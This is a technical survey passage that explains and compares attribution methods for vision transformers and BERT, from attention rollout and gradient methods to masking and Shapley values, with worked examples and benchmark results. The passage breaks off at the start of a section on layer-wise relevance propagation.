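# Comparing attribution methods for transformers on segmentation and sentiment benchmarks

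## What does an attribution method try to explain in a transformer?

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to one prediction. When an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", the method scores each pixel or small square of the photograph. When a text classifier labels a film review as positive, the method scores each word. These scores form a heat map when they are shown as colours over the image or text. According to *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), people usually want heat maps to debug a model, check it for bias, or help with other tasks.

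*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, a network design, for machine translation. It later became the standard design for language models and then spread to images. Many attribution methods predate that spread and were designed for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. These methods do not carry over easily to transformers, and following an input through a transformer helps show why.

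### An image in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which handles an image much as a language model handles a sentence. For example, the model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels times three colour channels). A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is a token, the unit that a transformer processes. The model places one extra token, called [CLS], before the 196 patch tokens. This token initially contains no information from the image.

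The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the "Base" model). Each layer contains a self-attention block, where tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms each token separately.

Self-attention works as follows. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. For a given token, it takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, this becomes:

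$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

ViT-Base runs 12 copies of this operation in parallel in every layer. Each copy, or head, has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers. The model joins the 12 outputs and projects them back to the full width of 768. Each head produces its own 197 by 197 table of attention weights, so a single image yields 144 tables, and the simplest attribution methods use only these.

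The output of a block does not replace the block's input. The model adds the two together, an arrangement that goes by the name of residual or skip connection. It also applies layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. With LN for layer normalisation and MSA for the multi-head attention just described, one layer turns the tokens z of the previous layer into new tokens in two steps:

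$$z'_{\ell}=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_{\ell}=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_{\ell}))+z'_{\ell}$$

(Vaswani and colleagues' original design normalises after the addition instead of before the block.)

After the last layer, a linear classifier converts the final state of the [CLS] token into class scores. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the classifier produces 1,000 scores. It does not use the final states of the 196 patch tokens. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) points out that attention must therefore carry information from the patches to the [CLS] token. The paper's model, DeiT-B, has the same architecture as ViT-Base but needs only ImageNet for training. An optional variant adds a second extra token that learns from another network's labels.

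### A film review in BERT

The text counterpart is BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained to fill in hidden words and then adapted to specific tasks with labelled examples. Suppose the review reads "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." BERT splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, in which common words appear whole and rarer words in pieces. It adds a [CLS] token at the front and a separator token at the end. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. The third matters little when there is only one text.

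From there the computation runs as in ViT, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues took ViT's Base configuration (12 layers, 12 heads, width 768) directly from BERT. A final linear layer converts the [CLS] state into one score for "positive" and one for "negative". Because the two models share this architecture, researchers can run the same attribution method on photographs and film reviews. Length is one practical difference, since the BERT model that Chefer and colleagues used accepts at most 512 tokens, which a long review easily exceeds.

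### What the scores mean

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution for a model f that takes an input x with d features and returns a single number. An attribution method returns a vector φ(f, x) of d numbers, which distributes credit or blame for that output among the features. For a classifier with many classes, f is the score of one chosen class. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "explanation". It does not cover, for instance, an account of the model's general rules or a description of what would have to change for the answer to change. The paper also separates attribution from causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside. Most methods compute something weaker than a causal effect, and the result always depends on a choice made in advance, such as which blank or average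 input to compare the real one with.

In a vision transformer, the features are often patches, not pixels. Chefer and colleagues, for example, compute one score per patch, arrange the scores in a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. The smooth blobs in the enlarged picture therefore come from 196 numbers, and any detail finer than a patch is an artefact of the interpolation.

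Some methods give signed scores, where a positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) shows this in a classifier older than transformers. For the class "sheep", the grass in a photograph received positive scores and a human face received negative ones. Unsigned scores cannot show this difference. Attention weights, for example, are never negative because they come out of a softmax, so a patch that counts strongly against a class can look the same as one that counts strongly for it.

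Attribution methods also differ in whether their explanations depend on the class. Given a photograph of a dog beside a cat, ViT computes a score for "dog" and another for "cat", and one can ask for an explanation of either. A class-specific method highlights the dog when explaining the first score and the cat when explaining the second, while a class-agnostic method returns the same map for both. Raw attention weights are class-agnostic because the model computes them before any class score and there is only one set per image. Other methods take the class as an input but still return nearly the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the conspicuous regions of the image, which tend to mask the class-specific part of the signal. The same problem arises in text. In the review above, a class-agnostic map may highlight both "drags" and "superb", although the two words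 support opposite labels.

### Why transformers are harder than convolutional networks

A convolution multiplies its input by weights that stay fixed once training ends, so it is fairly natural to credit each input with its value times its weight. Attention instead multiplies two quantities that the model computes from the same image, the attention weights and the values. For example, an attention weight of 0.2 times a value of 10 gives 2. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole 2, so each could be credited with all of it, but the credits would then add up to 4. Chefer and colleagues prove that a standard rule for passing credit backward preserves the total when a layer adds two signals but not, in general, when it multiplies them.

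Residual connections cause a different difficulty because the attribution method has to split credit between each block and the path around it. ViT-Base has 24 of these connections, two per layer. The individual credits can be far too large even when their total is correct. If the block contributes 101 and the path around it contributes −100, the sum is 1, but a proportional rule assigns credits of 101 and −100. Over many layers, these values can grow extremely large. Convolutional networks with residual connections can have the same problem, but transformers use these connections in every block.

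Many convolutional networks use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and some attribution rules rely on activations never being negative. ViT's feed-forward networks use GELU, which lets small negative values through. A negative activation times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so a rule that keeps only positive activations omits that contribution.

Finally, a token comes to represent more than its own patch. Self-attention connects every position with every other from the first layer on, whereas a convolution covers only a neighbourhood. By the last layer, the token that began as the upper left corner of the photograph may hold information from anywhere in it. A score for a token late in the network therefore does not necessarily apply to the patch in the same place, and attribution methods differ considerably in how they trace token scores back to patches.

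### Faithful and plausible heat maps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that asking whether a heat map is good mixes up two properties, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it agrees with what they consider the right evidence.

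Two classifiers can recognize the same object with similar accuracy but rely on different parts of the image. Bach and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of photographs in 20 categories. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that condenses local image features into a statistical summary and passes it to a linear classifier. On boats, the network had an average precision of 77.20% and the Fisher vector model 70.88%. The heat maps placed most of the relevance on the boat for the network, but on the water below it for the Fisher vector model.

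Suppose two attribution methods explain why the Fisher vector model labelled a photograph "boat". One highlights the hull and the other highlights the water. Most people would prefer the hull map. If the model relies on the water, however, the water map is faithful even though it looks wrong, while the hull map is plausible but unfaithful and hides a flaw that a user would want to know about.

Showing that the model really relies on the water requires evidence other than a heat map. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides some. The researchers gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land, and the Fisher vector model labelled it "aeroplane". A single picture is weak evidence, but their result for horses is stronger. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the set carried a copyright tag, and heat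 maps suggested that the Fisher vector model relied on it. Removing the tag stopped the model from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse".

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They extend this to labels and markings that people provide in advance. They also warn against measuring how much an explanation helps its users. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights contained no information about how the model works.

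### Four kinds of test

Comparisons of attribution methods on transformers rely mainly on four kinds of test, two for images and two for text.

| Test | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Object masks (images) | Compares the heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object | Plausibility |
| Patch removal (images) | Hides parts of the image in order of their scores and records how the classifier's output changes | Faithfulness |
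| Human rationales (text) | Compares the top-scored words with the words an annotator marked as the reason for the label | Plausibility |
| Word removal (text) | Deletes words in order of their scores, or keeps only the top ones, and records how the output changes | Faithfulness |

Perturbation tests check a heat map by removing parts of the input and measuring how the model's output changes. Positive perturbation removes the highest-scored parts first, and the output should fall quickly if the heat map is good. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-scored parts first, and the output should then stay stable for as long as possible. These tests measure faithfulness only indirectly, because nobody can observe a model's decision process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore describes all current faithfulness tests as proxies, each with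 its own assumptions.

The plausibility tests still provide some information about faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by their hulls, a faithful map should largely stay inside the boat's outline, and a method that scatters its scores over the sky has probably gone wrong. But the tester cannot tell from the outline whether the classifier works that way. Even if it does, it is unclear how much of the boat the map should cover. Chefer and colleagues note that the field has not settled whether a heat map should fill the whole object or mark only the few places that determined the decision. Even if the method is working correctly, a map that marks just the bow could do very well when the tester removes patches but poorly when compared with the outline.

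## How do methods based on attention, gradients and masking score each token?

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it makes a prediction, so the attribution methods that need the least computation take their scores directly from these weights. Gradient methods add a backward pass, which measures how a small change in any number inside the network would change a class score. Masking methods hide parts of the input, run the model again, and compare the outputs, without using the network's internal values.

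### Raw attention, rollout and attention flow

Raw attention uses only the last layer. It averages that layer's attention tables over the H heads and reads off the row of the [CLS] token, so that token j receives the score

$$s_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h[\text{CLS},j]$$

This takes one forward pass. But each layer mixes information across tokens, so a large last-layer weight on the token for "superb" need not mean that the word itself mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed this on a small six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Attention weights differed clearly between positions in the first couple of layers but were nearly uniform in higher layers.

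Their remedy is to trace attention back to the input. Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. Multiplying the weights along a path from the final [CLS] token down to an input token gives the share that travels along that path, and the token's score is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices computes this sum. To account for residual connections, rollout adds the identity matrix I to each layer's head-averaged attention matrix and halves the result, which keeps every row summing to one:

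$$R_\ell=\tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

The scores are the [CLS] row of the last R.

Here is the calculation for a transformer with two layers, one head and three tokens: [CLS], "drags" and "superb". Suppose the attention rows in layer 1 are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Adding the identity and halving gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+I)=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.15&0.25\\0.05&0.8&0.15\\0.1&0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

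In layer 2, only the [CLS] row matters. If it is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the same adjustment turns it into (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The final scores are then

$$0.7\,(0.6,0.15,0.25)+0.1\,(0.05,0.8,0.15)+0.2\,(0.1,0.2,0.7)=(0.445,\,0.225,\,0.33)$$

The first number is the score for [CLS] itself, which heat maps leave out. Raw attention would give "superb" twice the score of "drags" (0.4 against 0.2), while rollout gives it about one and a half times as much. Without the identity matrix, the two words would score almost the same, at 0.42 and 0.40. The gap between them therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the attention block and the path around it always contribute equally, which need not be true in a real network.

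Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities. A token's score is the maximum flow the pipes can carry between that token and the final [CLS] token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "drags" receives 0.15 through [CLS], 0.1 through its own token and 0.2 through the token for "superb", for a total of 0.45. The total for "superb" is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.55. These scores do not sum to one because the method computes each separately. They are also closer together than the rollout scores, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow tends to mark a set of important tokens without sharply distinguishing among them.

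Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For a model with d layers and n tokens, the number of operations grows with d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. For ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is roughly 470,000 operations for rollout and 217 billion for flow, ignoring constant factors. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason.

To check both methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. They compared this ranking of tokens with the ranking by attention, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Over 2,000 sentences, the average correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a small BERT-type model that classified the sentiment of sentences from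 film reviews, they compared against gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. In the verb task, a single noun usually determines the answer, so success there may not carry over to sentiment.

Chefer and colleagues object that rollout assumes attention combines linearly from layer to layer. They also note that it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel add up instead, and that it ignores the feed-forward networks and the values that attention multiplies. Like raw attention and attention flow, rollout is class-agnostic, so in the three-token example it gives "superb" the higher score whether the label being explained is positive or negative.

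### The dispute over attention as explanation

A separate dispute, over whether attention weights explain anything, began with recurrent models, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates its state at each word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read each text both forwards and backwards. A single attention layer on top gives each word's state a weight, and the classifier uses the weighted average of the states.

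Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they would agree with other measures of importance, and different weights would produce a different prediction. Neither held consistently. On IMDb film reviews, the rank agreement between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order, and attention's agreement with the effect of removing each word was about 0.3. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that mixing words before the attention layer weakens the link between a weight and its word, and a transformer mixes words in every layer.

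Jain and Wallace tested the second expectation by searching for alternative attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the model's weights were highest on "waste". They found other weights that were highest on "was", and the predicted probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

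Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but reject the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review and left the rest of the model unchanged. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, which the model reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Finding such weights does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

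"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One test set all the weights equal and retrained the model. The F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, and fell even less on two news datasets. The paper concluded that such news datasets cannot settle the question, because attention weights reveal little about a model that does not need them.

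Another test imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that sees every word in isolation. This network scored 0.905 on IMDb with these weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to predict like the original while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, but the resulting weights differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's did, and the simpler network performed poorly with them (0.700 on IMDb). On a medical task about types of anaemia, however, these weights did as well as the original ones.

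The guiding test shows that attention picks out words that are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words, because a word can be useful to a second model without having determined the first model's answer. The dispute also depends partly on what an explanation has to provide. Alternative weights are a serious objection if an explanation must be the only account of a prediction, but not if one reasonable account among several is enough. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments. These experiments used one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, so while they are a reason for caution about the 144 attention tables of a transformer, they do not settle how well a method that combines those tables will work.

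Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to change the model's decision. They found that attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than attention weights alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021).

### Gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to an input value is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. The simplest gradient map, saliency, shows the absolute value of this rate at each pixel. It measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. For example, a dark pixel can have a large gradient even though its value is close to zero.

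Gradient×Input multiplies the rate by the value. For a token whose vector holds the numbers x_{i1}, x_{i2} and so on, the score for class c is

$$s_i=\sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

If the model were linear with no constant term, these scores would be exact contributions that add up to the output. The method needs one forward and one backward pass. On images it can score individual pixels, so its maps can be finer than the 14 by 14 grid of patches.

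A transformer is not linear, however, so a local rate of change can be misleading. For example, if a model returns its single input up to a limit of 1, an input of 2 gives an output of 1. Small changes to the input at that point don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and Gradient×Input gives the input a score of zero, even though it is the model's only input.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

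$$s_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects every score. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero, even if the object is a black cat. Text is harder to handle because nothing lies halfway between a word and a blank. The method has to interpolate between the tokens' vectors, and the points along the path don't correspond to any text the model has processed. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a fixed number of steps, and 50 steps require 50 forward and 50 backward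 passes.

SmoothGrad addresses the noise in gradient maps. It makes N copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F_c(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x},\qquad \varepsilon_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

This takes N forward and N backward passes. The result is still a sensitivity, but smoother, and the scores do not sum to any particular quantity.

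All these formulas include the score of a chosen class, so their maps should depend on that class. But according to Chefer and colleagues, the maps barely change with the class in practice, except for Grad-CAM's.

### Moving Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks. Their last convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain feature occurs. With A^k_{ij} for the value of feature map k at position (i, j) and Z for the number of positions, Grad-CAM computes

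$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad s=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight α measures how strongly the class score depends on a feature across the whole image. Grad-CAM sums the feature maps, weighted by α, and sets negative results to zero, so its map contains only evidence for the class. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

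The classifier in ViT-Base reads only the [CLS] token, so all gradients at the final states of the 196 patch tokens are exactly zero. These states are the obvious counterpart and form 768 feature maps of 14 by 14, but using them gives a map that is zero everywhere.

Researchers therefore apply Grad-CAM at an earlier point in the network, where patch tokens can still influence [CLS], but they do not all choose the same point. Chefer and colleagues take the [CLS] row of attention weights from each of the last layer's 12 heads and arrange its 196 weights in a grid, which gives 12 feature maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the patch tokens as they enter the last layer, just after its first normalisation, which gives 768 feature maps, one for each token feature. The gradient reaches these features through the last attention block. Both papers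 call their method Grad-CAM, so a "Grad-CAM" score on ViT in one comparison may not predict how the other version would perform.

Nishankar and colleagues did not search for the layer that gave the best result. They describe the layer they used as the standard choice in a public Grad-CAM library. For transformers that average all their final tokens instead of using a [CLS] token, such as Swin, the last feature map works.

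### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Attention weights show where the model moved information from, and gradients show whether moving it raised the class score. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined the two in a class-specific version of rollout. For each layer, their generic attention method multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score y_c with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

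$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\Big)^{+}$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and the plus sign means that only positive values remain. The method starts from the identity matrix and updates it at each layer:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The scores are again the [CLS] row of the final R.

Unlike rollout, this method gives scores that depend on the class, as the three-token example shows. In layer 2, [CLS] attended to "drags" with weight 0.2 and to "superb" with weight 0.4. Suppose more attention to "superb" would raise the positive score at a rate of 1, and more attention to "drags" would lower it at the same rate. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives −0.2 for "drags" and 0.4 for "superb", so only "superb" keeps a score for the positive class. If the gradients have the opposite signs for the negative class, only "drags" keeps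 a score there.

Chefer and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM also uses attention and gradients, but it averages the gradients over positions before multiplying them by the attention. In this example the gradients average to zero over the two words, so with a single head Grad-CAM would return a blank map for either class.

The generic attention method takes one forward and one backward pass. Chefer and colleagues designed it for models that process images and text together, where attention also runs between the two inputs and needs additional update rules. A plain image or text classifier needs only the rule above. The method closely resembles their earlier Transformer Attribution, proposed in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which multiplies the gradient by relevance scores instead of attention weights. Those scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP),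 a set of rules for passing the class score backward through the network. LRP requires a special implementation of every layer, whereas the newer method needs only a few hooks, pieces of code that record a layer's values while the model runs. On ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in patch-removal tests and concluded that the LRP step is unnecessary.

### AttCAT and Contrast-CAT for text

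Generic attention multiplies gradients by attention weights but does not directly include the content of the attended tokens. AttCAT, a 2022 method for text classifiers, also uses the tokens' vectors, or activations. In every layer, it multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector, then weights the result by the attention the token receives. It sums these weighted results over the layers. This amounts to applying Gradient×Input throughout the network.

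Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, argue that a token's activation also holds much that has nothing to do with the class. Their example is the review "It is very slow.", where AttCAT does not identify "slow" as important for the negative label. Contrast-CAT subtracts a reference activation R, which comes from a text that the model almost certainly does not assign to the class. For token i and class c, the score is

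$$s_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat\alpha_i^{\ell}\sum_{j}\Big(\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_i^{\ell}}\odot(A_i^{\ell}-R_i^{\ell})\Big)_j$$

where A is the token's activation in layer ℓ, α̂ is its average attention in that layer and j runs over the entries of the vector. With R set to zero, the formula reduces in essence to AttCAT. The reference plays a similar role to the baseline in Integrated Gradients, except that it comes from real text instead of a blank.

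A single reference might share irrelevant features with the input, so Han and colleagues store 30 references per class, each with a score below 0.001 for that class. This produces 30 maps for each input. The method tests each map by removing its top-scored tokens one at a time and recording the average drop in the class probability. It then averages only the maps whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

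The 30 maps share one forward and one backward pass because the gradient does not depend on the reference. Selecting among the maps takes more computation. Removing ten tokens for each map, for example, takes 300 extra forward passes. The selection also complicates comparison with other methods, because Contrast-CAT chooses its maps with a word-removal test and Han and colleagues then measure its faithfulness by removing words. Some of its advantage could come from this selection, which could also be applied to other methods. The contrast itself does seem to contribute, since Han and colleagues got worse results with references from the same class as the input than with references from a different class.

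### Signed scores with BiCAM

Grad-CAM and generic attention discard negative values. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep them in BiCAM, a method for vision transformers. Each head's [CLS] output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so its product with its gradient splits neatly into one term per token. BiCAM sums these terms over heads and over the last two thirds of the layers (8 of 12 in ViT-Base):

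$$s_j=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\alpha^{(\ell)}_{h,j}\,\big(V^{(\ell)}_{h,j}\cdot w^{(\ell)}_{c,h}\big)$$

Here α is the attention from [CLS] to token j, V is that token's value vector and w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's [CLS] output. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative scores when the class is "tusker", and the reverse when the class is "zebra".

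Su and Luo point out that a negative score here only marks a direction in which a tiny change would lower the class score, and does not predict what would happen if the zebra were absent. The method adds scores from different layers at the same position, which assumes that a token still represents its own patch deep in the network.

BiCAM softens the model's attention weights by dividing the inputs of the softmax by a temperature of 2. On a set of photographs with several objects, the maps' overlap with the object masks was 0.370 at this temperature but only 0.105 at a temperature of 1, which gives the model's own attention. The patch-removal score barely changed (0.463 against 0.447). Softening the weights therefore made the maps cover objects better without making them much more faithful.

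### Masking parts of the input

Occlusion is the most direct masking method. It covers one region of the image with a grey or black square, runs the model, and records the drop in the class score:

$$s_i=F_c(x)-F_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

where the last term is the score with region i hidden. If the regions are the 196 patches of ViT-Base, a map takes 197 forward passes and no backward pass. The text version deletes or replaces one word at a time, which is the measure that both Jain and Wallace and Abnar and Zuidema used to judge attention. Masking methods are class-specific, and since every forward pass returns the scores of all classes, the same 197 passes yield a map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient method would need a separate backward pass for each.

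Occlusion fails when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "brilliant", and the model's positive score is 0.9 with either or both words and 0.5 with neither. Removing one word doesn't change the score, so each word gets an attribution of zero, even though removing both would eliminate the model's preference for the positive class.

RISE hides many regions at once. It generates N random masks, each of which covers some parts of the image and leaves others visible, and runs the model on every masked copy. A pixel's score is the average class score of the copies in which it was visible:

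$$s=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}F_c(x\odot M_n)\,M_n$$

The mask M_n is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. Dividing by the average mask value corrects for how often pixels were visible. RISE needs thousands of forward passes to average out the randomness of the masks. A pixel with no influence receives roughly the average score of all masked copies rather than zero, so only differences between pixels are informative.

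LIME also starts from randomly masked copies but fits a simple model to the results. It divides the image into regions of similar colour and texture (superpixels), or the text into words. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the class score from which regions are visible:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(F_c(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$$

In this formula, z_i is 1 if region i is visible in a copy and 0 otherwise, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. The coefficient w_i is the score of region i and can be negative. Its meaning depends on how the regions are drawn and on how well a linear model fits the transformer near this input.

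SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the input parts, and the payoff v(S) is the class score when only the parts in set S are visible. With d parts in total, part i receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The Shapley value of part i is the change in the score when i is added to the parts before it, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. In the example with two redundant words, whichever word comes first raises the score by 0.4 and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each word's value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.4, which is the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

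Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for images, since 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ subsets. Practical versions sample subsets, which introduces some error. ViT-Shapley instead trains a second network to predict the Shapley values of all patches in one pass. This moves the computation from explanation to training. Su and Luo cite 19 hours of training for a dataset with ten classes, and they left ViT-Shapley out of their ImageNet results because it did not scale to 1,000 classes.

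All these methods depend on what replaces the hidden part. A photograph with grey squares or a review with missing words is unlike the model's training data, so the output may change partly because the input is unusual, not only because evidence is missing.

### Costs and the choice of competitors

The table compares the computation needed to produce one heat map for one class. A method is "class-specific" if its formula depends on the class, whether or not its maps differ much between classes in practice.

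| Method | Passes through the model | Class-specific | Can show evidence against the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1 forward | No | No |
| Attention flow | 1 forward, plus a slow maximum-flow calculation | No | No |
| Gradient×Input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and 1 backward per noisy copy | Yes | Only as sensitivity |
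| Grad-CAM, generic attention | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | No |
| AttCAT, BiCAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Yes |
| Contrast-CAT | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus forward passes to select maps | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | 1 forward, plus 1 per hidden region | Yes | Yes |
| RISE | Thousands of forward passes | Yes | Only relative to other pixels |
| LIME, SHAP | 1 forward per masked copy | Yes | Yes |
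| ViT-Shapley | 1 forward through a second network, after training it | Yes | Yes |

These computational demands influenced which methods researchers compared. Chefer and colleagues left out masking and Shapley methods because they required too much computation and were too different from their own. Their patch-removal test used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Occlusion alone, with one patch hidden at a time, would have required almost 10 million forward passes to produce the maps, and RISE with 4,000 masks would have required 200 million. Because the comparison excluded these methods, Transformer Attribution's lead is only over other methods that use the network's internal values.

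Occlusion, RISE and LIME reappeared in 2026, when Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. They also included GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients and avoids most of the masking. To limit the computation, they used 1,000 images and a single random seed, and cut the repetitions in one faithfulness test from the usual 100 to 20. For text, Han and colleagues compared Contrast-CAT with eleven other methods in 2025, but did not include occlusion, LIME or SHAP.

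## How do relevance-propagation methods trace a prediction back to the input?

Unlike gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score itself among the input's pixels or words. It treats the score as the relevance of the chosen class's output unit, distributes that relevance among the units that fed it, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. LRP dates from 2015, two years before the transformer, and its original rules suit convolutional networks. Later versions mostly add rules for the parts of a transformer that those networks lack.

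### Sharing relevance in a linear layer

Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the bias. LRP shares the relevance of an output among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. If output j is z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j and has relevance R_j, input i receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

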